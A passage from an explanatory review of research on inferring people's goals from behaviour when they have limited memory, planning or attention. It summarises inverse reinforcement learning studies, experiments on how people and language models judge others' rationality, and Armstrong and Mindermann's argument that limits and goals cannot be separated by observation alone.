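- prefers orange, large budget: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
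- prefers blue, small budget: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- prefers blue, large budget: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The learner ends up with an 83% probability that the person prefers orange, and an 83% probability that the budget is small. If it had assumed that everyone has a large budget, the probability that the person prefers orange would have been 50%, because the two choices, one for each star, would have cancelled each other out.

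Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. This lets the learner add up over every possible budget without running the person's algorithm separately for each one. A search that runs for 20 steps produces the answers for 1 through 19 steps along the way, so the learner only needs to run the longest search.

Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, simulated people with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps walked through mazes with five exits, each with a reward unknown to the learner. The budget model predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, against 20% for a softmax model with fitted noise. The softmax model was a weak baseline, since there are only four directions to move in and guessing should score about 25%. The budget model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, so they attribute its remaining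 mistakes to errors in the rewards it inferred. This is a slight problem for anyone who mainly wants to infer goals, because the learner got the goals partly wrong even though it got the limits right and the data fitted its assumptions exactly.

The other tasks used real people. In a colour game, a speaker sees three patches and describes one for a listener to pick out. If two of the patches are purplish, a thoughtful speaker may call the bluer one "blue", because "purple" could mean either. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about what the other player will think. Jacob and colleagues trained on 80% of 46,994 recorded rounds of the game. With a separate budget for each level of skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time. Softmax scored 83.9%, and a model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%. When the budgets varied with the difficulty of the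 colours instead, the budget model scored 82.7%, slightly worse than the model without this reasoning.

Results were similar in chess. The budget model predicted 44.17% of players' moves, compared with 43.77% for the best earlier method, which adjusts the weight given to players' search versus their instinct. The players' goal was already known, since everyone was playing to win.

Modelling the budget hardly improved predictions of real people's actions, but the inferred budgets showed clear patterns. The learner inferred that stronger chess players search more, even though this assumption wasn't built in. It also inferred that players search more against strong opponents and when they have more time per move. In the colour game, it inferred that the least successful pairs took words literally, while better ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. This is decent evidence that the budget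 measures something real about the person, and it might be useful to an assistant even if it doesn't improve predictions. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use it to give a hint where someone's search is likely to fall short.

### A memory that fades

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) models limited memory, and is the case closest to the post-it note. Its everyday example is someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. The search may be sensible for a person whose memory of the last hour is patchy, even though it looks silly to anyone who saw where the phone was.

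A standard planning model uses each new observation to update a person's beliefs, then discards it. Zhu and colleagues' model keeps the whole record of what the person has seen and done but lets it decay, so a memory process may alter any entry at each step. The person then forms beliefs from the altered record as if it were accurate, and takes the action that looks best given those beliefs, with some softmax noise. A change to an old entry therefore also changes what the person believes about the past.

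The test is a T-maze, which researchers have long used to study working memory in animals. The person starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and at the top the corridor branches towards two more objects. The person earns a reward for reaching the one that matches the object in the room, and the reward shrinks the longer this takes. At every step, the person has a probability θ of forgetting each stored sighting of the object.

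Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for different values of θ:

- With perfect memory (θ = 0), the person steps down, sees the object and walks straight to its match.
- At θ = 0.4, they linger and look at the object several times.
- At θ = 0.7, they often forget on the way, go back and check again.
- With no memory at all (θ = 1), they skip the room and guess.

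The lingering, the trips back and the guess are each the best the person can do with the memory they have, but an observer who assumes perfect memory would mistake the first two for dithering and the guess for indifference to the reward. At θ = 0.4, for instance, a single sighting survives three rounds of forgetting only 22% of the time. After three looks in a row, the chance that at least one sighting is still remembered three rounds after the last look is about 37%.

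To infer θ from the person's movements, the learner also has to track what the person currently remembers, which it can't see. Doing this exactly is infeasible because the number of possible altered records grows too quickly as the person keeps moving, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. The outer layer is a set of possible values of θ, and each value has an inner set of guesses about what the person currently remembers. When the person moves, the learner lets each guessed memory decay at the rate θ, works out what the person would then believe, and checks how likely someone with those beliefs would be to make the observed move. It then gives more weight to the values of θ whose guesses predicted the move well.

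In simulations, the average estimate of θ was within 0.01 of the truth after 100 steps. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. Before the estimate settled, the learner sometimes had trouble distinguishing values such as 0.4 and 0.6, which produce similar behaviour. The extended version of *More Than Irrational* (2025) reports that the method also worked at other levels of random error, except the highest, where it was slower and less accurate.

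Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant on top of this. It could do nothing, remind the person of something they had seen, or, for a larger penalty, suggest the next move. It learned to leave people with good memories mostly alone, to give moderately forgetful people reminders and some suggestions, and to suggest moves to those who would immediately forget a reminder. It gave most of its help just before the turn at the top, where forgetting is harmful. The simulated people were easy to help, though, because they believed every reminder and followed every suggestion when they were unsure enough what to do.

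The method as tested doesn't infer the person's goal, which is a large gap for anyone interested in the post-it note. The learner knows from the start that the person wants to reach the matching object, and the assistant even knows where that object is. The method could probably handle unknown goals if its outer layer consisted of pairs of a goal and a value of θ. But Zhu and colleagues had to train 11 policies in advance, one for each value of θ they considered. Two possible goals would require 22 policies, and a thousand candidate rewards, as in Ghosal and colleagues' grids, would require 11,000. People with no memory may also behave like people with no interest in the object, since both would skip the room at the bottom.

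### What does each learner have to be told?

None of these methods starts from nothing, and they differ a good deal in what somebody has to supply.

| Method | Limit | Supplied in advance | Inferred | Actions observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | False beliefs, weak self-control | The world, the kinds of people to consider | Goal, beliefs, discounting, noise | Invented routes on a grid |
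| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Short planning | The world, a list of goals, how much people search | Goal, current plan | Simulated puzzles, plus five people |
| Jacob and colleagues | Little thinking | The person's algorithm and, in chess, the goal | Budgets, and the reward in the mazes | Simulated mazes, real colour games and chess |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fading memory | The world, the goal, the way memory fades | Forgetting rate, current memory | Simulated T-maze |

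*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) presents a general framework that explicitly divides the description of a person into a part the researcher imposes and a part the learner estimates. The researcher can impose the goal and measure how far people fall short of it, as Zhu and colleagues do, or impose the limit and infer the goal. Jarrett and colleagues complain that nearly all earlier work does the latter and assumes that people have almost no limits. In their own example, the person maximises reward minus penalties for making complicated decisions, holding an unusual picture of the world and changing beliefs in unusual ways. This resembles the definition of "optimal relative to limits" used for the note, in which the person subtracts a penalty for thinking, except that here the learner can estimate the size of the penalties from behaviour.

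They also describe what happens when a person doesn't fit the learner's model. The learner picks the settings whose predicted behaviour is closest to what it saw, so it always returns an answer from the set of people it can describe. If Zhu and colleagues' learner watched someone who went back to the room because they enjoyed looking at the ball, it would report that the person had a poor memory. Evans and colleagues come closest to dealing with this, because their learner compares several explanations, but somebody still had to think of those explanations first.

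All of these programs also assume that a person's limits stay much the same. Zhu and colleagues' θ and Evans and colleagues' k are constants. Jacob and colleagues let the budget vary between decisions but not the distribution it comes from. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues) models people who are still learning to act well, in two ways. In one, the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that on average they eventually do about as well as if they had known the best course from the start. In the other, their behaviour gradually approaches softmax. For each, the paper proves either that a method of inferring the reward comes with guarantees or that no guarantee is possible. Neither model includes what is holding the person back, only how well they do over time, so an assistant couldn't use them to decide whether to offer a reminder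 or an explanation.

The amount of computation grows quickly as the learner has more unknowns to infer. Evans and colleagues check every combination of beliefs, utilities, type, discount rate and noise on a grid of values. Ten values for each of these five quantities would give 100,000 combinations, and the learner has to work out how a person with each combination would plan. The later methods save time, but with tradeoffs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix how persistent people are and extend plans only when needed, which took under a second per action in the keys-and-gems maze but 28 seconds in the hacker example. Jacob and colleagues get results for all the budgets from one run, but only if the person's thinking resembles an algorithm that can stop at any time. Zhu and colleagues can follow a person in real time because they did the slow computation beforehand.

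Faster computers will help with this, but the learner still has to be told about the person's situation in advance. A grid comes with a complete list of places and moves, but in an office somebody has to know that there is a drawer within reach, that the system rejects short passwords and that nobody installed a password manager. The learner also needs a believable model of memory. Zhu and colleagues admit that theirs, which erases each sighting with a fixed probability, is probably too simple for realistic people. It leaves out rehearsal, which made nearly all the difference for Bonneau and Schechter's participants. Korbar and colleagues did give their simulated password users a proper psychological model of forgetting, but nobody used it to infer the users' goals from their actions.

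## Do people allow for one another's limits, and do language models?

A colleague who walks past the monitor usually already knows about the drawer, the strict password rules and the missing password manager, and has probably forgotten a few passwords too. Most people in that position would guess within a second or two that the note is there because the password is hard to remember. If people can do this so easily, the inference is possible, and their method may be worth copying. Ho and Griffiths recommend studying how people do it for that reason, and because people will read intentions into whatever a robot does.

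People don't always get it right. Security experts misjudged ordinary users for years, so it's worth asking which limits people allow for and when.

### Watching someone make mistakes

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested how people infer goals from actions that go wrong. They started from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program, in which a person plans a little, acts and plans again, and so can make bad plans, like leaving the house without the keys and getting locked out. Alanqary and colleagues added two kinds of mistake. At each step, the person has a small chance of confusing the goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "fiery" has "firey" in mind. The person also has a small chance of doing something they hadn't planned, such as dropping a block.

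An observer can often tell these mistakes apart by how long they last. Someone who takes one step out of the door and turns back for their keys may just have stepped too far, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot them. In the maze experiment, the best-fitting chance of an unplanned action was 5% per step. Ten accidental steps in a row would therefore have a probability of at most 0.05^10, or one in ten trillion, whereas a single bad plan would explain all ten.

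In the maze experiment, 18 people watched 16 animations of a figure collecting keys to reach one of three gems. Whenever an animation paused, the viewers picked the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal. They earned more money for putting more probability on the right one. In one animation, the figure wants the red gem but makes the planning mistake described in the last section, using its key on the first of two doors and getting stuck at the second. Viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew it would never get there. The softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one the figure could then reach without a key.

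In the second experiment, 27 people watched a figure stack lettered blocks into one of five words. One figure wants "pear" but builds "paer". Viewers realised that the word was "pear" once all four letters were in the tower. The softmax model preferred words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. (Read from the bottom, "paer" is "reap", so moving each block once onto a new tower is enough. Fixing "pear" takes six moves.)

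The program that allowed for all the relevant mistakes matched people's average judgments best overall, with correlations of 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the words. However, simpler models did slightly better on accidental steps in the maze, and the softmax model did surprisingly well on bad plans in the word puzzle, probably because one or two moves could undo them. Alanqary and colleagues designed the mistakes themselves and tuned every model to the viewers' answers, so the correlations don't show how well the program would predict judgments of everyday mistakes.

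The viewers often couldn't say what had gone wrong. When asked after the last two animations, they never reported a mistake that wasn't there, but they noticed only 81% of the real ones in the maze and 70% in the word puzzle. They identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. People seem able to infer the right goal without consciously noticing the mistake. If so, engineers who want to copy the method can't simply ask people how they do it.

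### What the walker didn't notice

People also simplify the world before they plan. Someone crossing a city may treat every building as an obstacle and miss the shortcuts through the few that are unlocked. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this simplified picture a construal. Its example is a person who stands in a bike lane because they don't know what it is. An observer who overlooks this might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

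In the model, the person plans with a simplified transition function T̃ instead of the true one, T. The learner infers this construal together with the reward, much as Evans and colleagues' learner infers beliefs together with preferences.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a learner's performance can differ if it ignores construals. The limit is γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)², multiplied by the largest difference between T and T̃ for any state and action, where γ is the discount factor and |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The first part of the formula grows quickly with γ. If |R|max is 1, it is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The actual harm may be far smaller, but the potential harm is greater for a learner that plans further ahead.

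They tested the idea in mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks have light blue notches that a person can walk through, but not everybody notices them. In the hardest case, somebody who prefers pink and hasn't noticed the notches walks through three mazes. In the first, they can get to pink by going round the blocks. In the other two, the only way to pink is through a notch, so they go to yellow.

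Counting visits alone favours yellow by two to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose their favourite 90% of the time if both goals seem reachable, and otherwise go to the only one that does. If the learner assumes that the person knows about the notches, the probability that pink is the favourite is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.081), or 10%. If it starts with even odds on whether they know, the probability rises to 83%, because someone who prefers pink and hasn't noticed the notches would probably make all three trips. Rane and colleagues' learners showed the same contrast, and the one without construals was confidently wrong.

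Rane and colleagues then showed the walks to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred that the person preferred pink. In the other three cases, where the person knew about the notches or preferred yellow anyway, 98 or 99% got the preference right. The answers correlated at 0.970 with the learner that modeled construals and at 0.757 with the one that didn't. Each correlation rests on only four points, so the 70% is better evidence.

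Participants had a lot of help even with that result. They read in the instructions that the notches were hard to see, that people might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think it's accessible. So the experiment shows that most people can use a limit they have been told about, but it doesn't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. Evans and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging, because their human judges suggested ignorance without being given a list when they explained Alice's and Beth's walks to lunch in their own words.

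### How this person usually acts

Observers also learn how a particular person tends to behave. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger argue that people expect others to be efficient relative to their own baseline rather than by an objective standard. In one experiment, viewers quickly learned a person's odd way of moving and discounted it when judging their goal. In another, viewers could explain extra movements however they liked. Whether they cited a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that person, not on how efficient the path was objectively.

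The same idea would help with the post-it note. If the office worker's monitor is already covered in notes about meetings and birthdays, one more note with a password on it is weak evidence about security. If they never write anything else down, the password must be a special case. But knowing this baseline wouldn't be enough to explain the habit. The worker might write everything down because they have a poor memory or because they like stationery, and each case would need different help.

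### What a pause reveals

People also pay attention to how long somebody thinks. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives the example of a guard watching a person approach a locked conference room on the way to a lounge. If the person stops outside the door for a long time, they probably wanted to get in, but if they walk straight past, they were probably going to the lounge.

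The researchers used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The 95 participants who remained after a few were excluded had first tried 23 puzzles themselves, then watched someone else's opening moves and judged which of two targets that player was aiming for. Some pairs of clips differed only in one move, and others only in the length of one pause.

Moves influenced people's judgments most. Pauses mattered less, mainly when the moves were uninformative. This weighting looks sensible, given how long the participants had taken over the puzzles themselves. They had thought for an average of 2.84 seconds when the target was easy and 7.75 seconds when it was hard. When targets differed only in whether they had one good path or two, the averages were 5.94 and 6.83 seconds. If thinking times were exponentially distributed with these averages, an eight-second pause would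 favour the hard target over the easy one by about two to one, but the target with two good paths over the target with one by only 1.04 to one.

Zhang and colleagues also made some targets impossible to reach. Before seeing any moves, participants chose the possible target over the impossible one 61% of the time. Once they had seen the player move, whether a target was possible hardly affected their choices. They were right not to rule out impossible goals, since they had typically taken about 15 steps themselves before giving up on an impossible puzzle. A learner that excludes such goals from the start, as many planning programs do, would make the same mistake as the learner that assumed the cafe's customer knew it was closed.

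Thinking time can also reveal how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. In a common psychological model, people gather evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, so a strong preference leads to a quick decision. Suppose someone likes tea enough to choose it over coffee 98.2% of the time. In the simplest version of this model, doubling the strength of the preference raises that to 99.97% but cuts the average decision time almost in half. Over 20 choices, someone with the weaker preference still has a 70% chance of never picking coffee, so their choices alone would often look the same as those of someone with the stronger preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this idea in a learning algorithm that estimates preferences from both choices and response times, and argues that the times help most when preferences are strong.

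Pauses are hard to interpret because people pause for many reasons. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) reports that Berke and colleagues have shown that people can use the length of a pause alone to estimate how long someone was distracted. An office worker who spends a minute trying out phrases before writing a password on a post-it note probably wanted one they could remember, but one who writes the note at once might not care, or might have learned years ago that they forget passwords.

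### Where people go wrong

So far people look like good judges, but when they see a single choice without any sign of a limit, they seem to assume that the chooser has none. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which participants ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a certain item. For example, choosing one candy over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian learner that assumes people tend to choose what they like best.

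That assumption is reasonable for candy, but people also apply it to choices where it is less accurate. Liu and colleagues cite Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people underestimate how far others' attitudes to risk depart from neutrality. If most people avoid a gamble, observers expect them to avoid it, but less than they actually do.

The findings may differ because people allow for limits mainly when something brings the limit to mind. In the mazes, viewers could see the second locked door or had read about the notches, so a limit was an obvious explanation. With the candy, there was nothing to forget or overlook.

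Observers may also think of the wrong alternatives. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) discusses the possibility that people compare an action with only a few others that the situation brings to mind, because considering every possible action would take too long. A colleague with an excellent memory might think of memorising the password, an option the worker never really had.

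Another source of error is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. It might explain some of the 30% who got the hardest maze wrong, since they could see the notches and had just read what the notches were for.

### What did language models assume in 2024?

Language models now interpret much of what people ask for. Nobody programs a model of human behaviour into them, so any assumptions they make about people come from training. In April and May 2024, Liu and colleagues tested five models to identify these assumptions.

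In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices. The researchers compared these predictions with what people chose and with a simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability). In the second task, the models did Jern and colleagues' ranking of 47 decisions by comparing two at a time.

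This table shows the rank correlations when the models reasoned in writing before answering:

| | Gambles: with people's choices | Gambles: with the rational rule | Candy: with people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with the rational rule, so every model overestimated how closely people follow it, and the strongest models did so the most. When the models had to answer immediately, their predictions were less rational but mostly no closer to people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

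The models' predictions partly reflected how people depart from the rule. They mostly had a correlation of around 0.6 with real choices, compared with 0.48 for the rule alone. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers have predicted these choices well, both with fairly simple programs trained on the same data and with a language model that received extra training on it. The choices are therefore predictable, but the models of 2024 had not learned to predict them well. One reason may be that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text that models learn from.

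With candy, GPT-4o drew almost the same conclusions from other people's choices as human observers did. When the items were electric shocks instead, the correlation fell to 0.87, still the highest of the five. But those observers themselves assume that people are nearly rational, and everyone in the task has all the options in front of them and nothing to remember. A learner could therefore score 0.97 on this task and still misinterpret the post-it note.

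Liu and colleagues suggest that developers distinguish between matching how people behave and matching how people expect others to behave. A model that simulates voters or customers needs to match how people behave. For a model that interprets actions, I would add that human expectations are a poor target where they are wrong.

### What has changed since then?

A later set of models shows some of the same tendency. In *Guess the Number*, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to, say, half the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best answer is about 25. But if they have all worked that out, the best answer is about 12.5, and so on down to zero. Real players usually stop after a step or two, so someone who reasons all the way to zero tends to lose.

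Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play versions of 16 classic experiments (HSE University, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*). The models adjusted sensibly to descriptions of their opponents, choosing numbers near zero against game theorists and much higher ones against first-year students, but they still tended to expect people to reason more than they do. The preprint, *Strategizing with AI* (2025), makes an exception for Llama. It also reports that none of the models found the dominant strategy in the two-player game, an easy step because the lower number always wins.

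Several studies from 2026 examine how newer models make decisions themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with people on risky choices. Models trained to reason chose nearly rationally no matter how the researchers presented the gambles, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be a key factor in this difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise finds that models that think before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In economic and financial decisions, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

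A model can choose rationally without expecting people to do the same. In 2024 the two went together in GPT-4o, whose answers were about as rational when it played a participant (a correlation of 0.90 with the rule) as when it predicted one (0.94). But *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models have become better at predicting human behaviour, sometimes with deliberate help, but still make decisions by different mechanisms from people. It warns that a model can make the same choices as people through a different process.

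The study by Yang and colleagues comes closer to interpretation. They tested 150 people and several models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a simplified version of *The Mind*, a card game for two. Both players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating, so the only clue to the other player's cards is how long they wait. Suppose the last card was a 10, you hold a 40, and your partner waits about half a second for each number in the gap. With a 20 they would have played after five seconds. If ten seconds pass in silence, their lowest card is probably above 30, and you can become more confident about playing yours. In symbols, the probability that the partner's lowest card is k is

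P(k | silent until t) ∝ P(silent until t | k) × P(k).

This inference works backward from silence, just as a learner works backward from an action to a goal. A strategy of this kind best explained how the larger models played, and how people played with the more sophisticated partners. Some models that played through text prompts were faster and more successful than the most efficient human players, although their playing time was simulated.

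People adapted more to their partners than GPT-6 Astra did. With one type of partner, people's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of the game to 12.6% in the last, while the model's barely changed, from 9.5% to 9.4%. With another, people's fell from 14.6% to 10.7% and the model's from 10.0% to 7.2%. Yang and colleagues describe the model's adaptation as limited, which seems fair for the first partner. With the second, however, the model's error rate fell by about the same proportion as people's, from a lower starting rate.

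*The Mind* goes further than ranking candy by testing whether a model can infer what someone knows from what they do. But the partners were programs that had no trouble remembering or planning. None of these experiments centred on the harder case, in which a person's action reflects a limit or a mistake and the model has to infer the goal behind it.

### Knowing about limits and using that knowledge

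A current language model can presumably explain why people write passwords on post-it notes, since its training text must contain many complaints about passwords. But it may not account for forgetfulness when it has to infer what someone wants from a log of their tenth password reset.

Several experiments hint at such a gap. In *Guess the Number*, models adjusted their answers for students, who reason less than game theorists, but not by enough. In *The Mind*, the prompts stated how many seconds had passed, yet changing how often the researchers asked whether to play still changed how long a model waited, though larger models were less sensitive to this. In the gambling task, asking the models to reason first made them predict more rational choices from people.

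A direct test could use pairs of records that differ only in the person's limits. In one record, an office worker with no password manager writes a strong password on a note. In the other, the worker has a password manager and knows how to use it, but writes the note anyway. With the invented figures from earlier, the probability that the worker cares about security should be about 67% in the first case and 26% in the second. The prompt shouldn't mention memory, because that would give the model part of the explanation. If a model can explain forgetting when asked but gives the same answer for both workers, it isn't applying that knowledge when it infers their goals.

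## Can behaviour alone separate a person's limits from their goals?

The answers expected in that test, 67% and 26%, are right only for a learner that knows how forgetful the worker is and whether they have a password manager. Every learner so far has likewise been told which limits people have, or at least been given a short list to choose from. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that without such help a learner can't infer both the limits and the goals from what people do, however much data it has.

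### One policy, many explanations

Their argument starts by giving the learner far more than it could ever collect. The learner knows how the world works and knows the person's policy, π, which is what they would do in every possible situation. It could watch them for another hundred years and see nothing it hadn't predicted. It still lacks the person's reward function, R, and their planner, p, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's name for the behavioural model. A planner takes any reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, biases and limits. The learner knows only that

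p(R) = π.

Inferring both a person's limits and their goals from behaviour alone is a bit like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward fits the behaviour. For any reward R, the observed policy π is explained by a planner p that ignores the reward and always returns π. The proof is trivial, as they note, but a learner that can't rule out any reward also can't act safely on the person's behalf. Whatever it does, there is some reward that fits the evidence under which its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half the worst possible.

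Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best actions unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the learner can't tell the two versions apart. Some ambiguities disappear once the learner sees the person in enough different situations, but the ambiguity between limits and goals remains because π already specifies the person's behaviour in every situation.

### Rival accounts of the note

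Suppose that the office worker writes strong passwords on notes, and would use a password manager if they had one. Here are five pairs of planner and goal that fit:

| Planner | Goal | What the note is |
|---|---|---|
| Does the best they can with a poor memory | To keep intruders out | The best available option |
| Always does what they most want at that moment | To do exactly what they in fact do | A complete success |
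| Always does what they least want at that moment | To avoid exactly what they in fact do | A complete failure |
| Does the same thing whatever they want | None | A reflex |
| Acts as if their goal were its opposite, with a poor memory | To let intruders in | A botched attempt to get hacked |

All five make the same prediction about every action in every situation, so no further observation of the worker can favour one over another.

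The last row follows from the softmax formula, where β and U appear only as the product βU. If both change sign, every probability stays the same. A worker with β = −1 who values a break-in at +100 and a series of lockouts at +20 writes the note 99.9% of the time, exactly like a worker with β = 1 who values them at −100 and −20. No number of notes would change the odds between these two workers. The learners in earlier sections excluded the first worker because they all assumed that β was at least zero.

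### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most people would reject the last four rows as contrived. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, which is Occam's razor, and one would expect it to work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue in three steps:

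1. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. Anyone who has p and R can recover π with one short instruction, "apply p to R", so a program for the pair is nearly a program for π.
2. Some of the strange pairs are hardly any longer than the policy. For the worker who wants to do exactly what they do, the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The planner just picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
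3. The sensible pair is longer. It has to contain information that isn't in π, such as how much of the worker's behaviour comes from a poor memory and how much from indifference.

The first two steps hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Somebody could design a language that writes the sensible pair as the single symbol 0, but they would have to know that pair first.

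Armstrong and Mindermann state the third step as a conjecture and support it with several observations, which are decent reasons but not proof. A sensible account must specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and sometimes within one person over time. People have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

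Much of the argument holds without the third step. If the sensible pair were as short as the strange ones, the learner still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them. The first and last rows of the table are about equally complex either way, because you can turn the first into the last by changing "highest" to "lowest" in the planner and dropping the minus sign from the value of a break-in.

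If the conjecture is right, a prior that favours simplicity makes the sensible pair much less likely than a strange one. Such a prior commonly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair needs 100 more bits than a strange one, it starts out about 10^30 times less likely. More data can't change that ratio, because both pairs predict the data equally well.

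Other measures of complexity don't seem to help the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward alone, and requiring the two to be similarly complex. They argue that each test still accepts some strange pair of planner and reward.

They conclude that the learner needs what they call normative assumptions about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't get these from observation alone. The same must be true of people, who judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. The viewers in the last section who recognised that someone building "paer" wanted "pear" must have assumed that people mostly try to get what they want. Nearly everyone accepts this weak assumption, but the viewers couldn't have derived it from the blocks.

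### A complete record with nothing marked as a mistake

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point less formally in 2015. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty, but he thought it was still wide open.

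For the office worker, such a table would record that they write a note today, would memorise the password after a few dozen rehearsals, and would use a password manager if somebody installed one. But it would not mark any entry as a mistake. A learner could imitate the worker by copying the table, but to do better than the worker it would have to decide which entries to keep and which to correct. Predicting more accurately, the usual aim in machine learning, does not help with that decision. Christiano therefore thought that the model of people's errors was the main part of the problem, and doubted that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

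He was more optimistic about narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, it's fairly clear what a mistake is, and a simple error model does well enough. He didn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought cognitive scientists might eventually find that the question isn't well defined, in which case even a perfect learner couldn't find an answer.

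Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision as well as the decision itself. They imagine a poker player who holds a full house and calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money, or she may have concluded from his confidence that he holds four tens and be calling because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by losing. The two goals are opposites in this hand, and she is perfectly rational in both cases.

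Her reasoning would show whether she wants to win or lose. She wants to win if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when those chances are above 50%, and to lose if she estimates them from her opponent's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%. But this works only if the observer knows which part of her reasoning represents her chance of winning. A program's variables may have helpful names, but nothing in a brain is labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could watch a real player in other hands, but add that doing so already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

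### Ninety-nine days of boring work

In practice, a learner doesn't have the complete table, so it can also settle on an explanation that more data would refute. Steinhardt and Evans, for example, describe a learner that sees someone do 99 days of boring work towards a goal on day 100 and wrongly concludes that the person loves boring work.

One objection is that knowing the right goal should also help predict the details of behaviour. Someone studying for an exam reads particular chapters in a particular order, and a learner that knew about the exam could anticipate this. It should then do better on a more detailed measure of prediction, such as the probability it assigned to all of the person's actions. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but point out that similar expectations have been wrong before. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet the language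 models that best predicted the next word treated text as little more than a string of words.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a learner with the false goal gives boring work a 99% probability every day. The probability it gives the whole record is 0.99^99 × 0.01, or 0.0037. Another learner has the true goal but predicts a little less precisely how the person will pursue it, and gives each of the 100 actions 94%. The probability it gives the whole record is 0.94^100, or 0.0021. The record is therefore more probable under the learner with the false goal, though it would be less probable if the second learner gave each action 95%.

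A learner that wrongly infers that a person loves boring work will predict that they carry on with it even when a shortcut appears, while somebody who wants the result will presumably take the shortcut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that learners could focus on getting predictions like this right, because they are the most closely tied to the reward. This would expose the mistake about boring work but not the strange pairs in the table, which are built from the complete policy and so already include what the person does when a shortcut appears.

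### Can resource rationality tell the learner which limits are likely?

If the learner needs assumptions, an obvious candidate is resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make good use of limited mental resources. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose building it into the learner's prior. They object to using a list of known biases instead, because the list would depend on what psychologists happen to have discovered. Researchers can use resource rationality to predict deviations, then check whether people show them. They claim only that this prior "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

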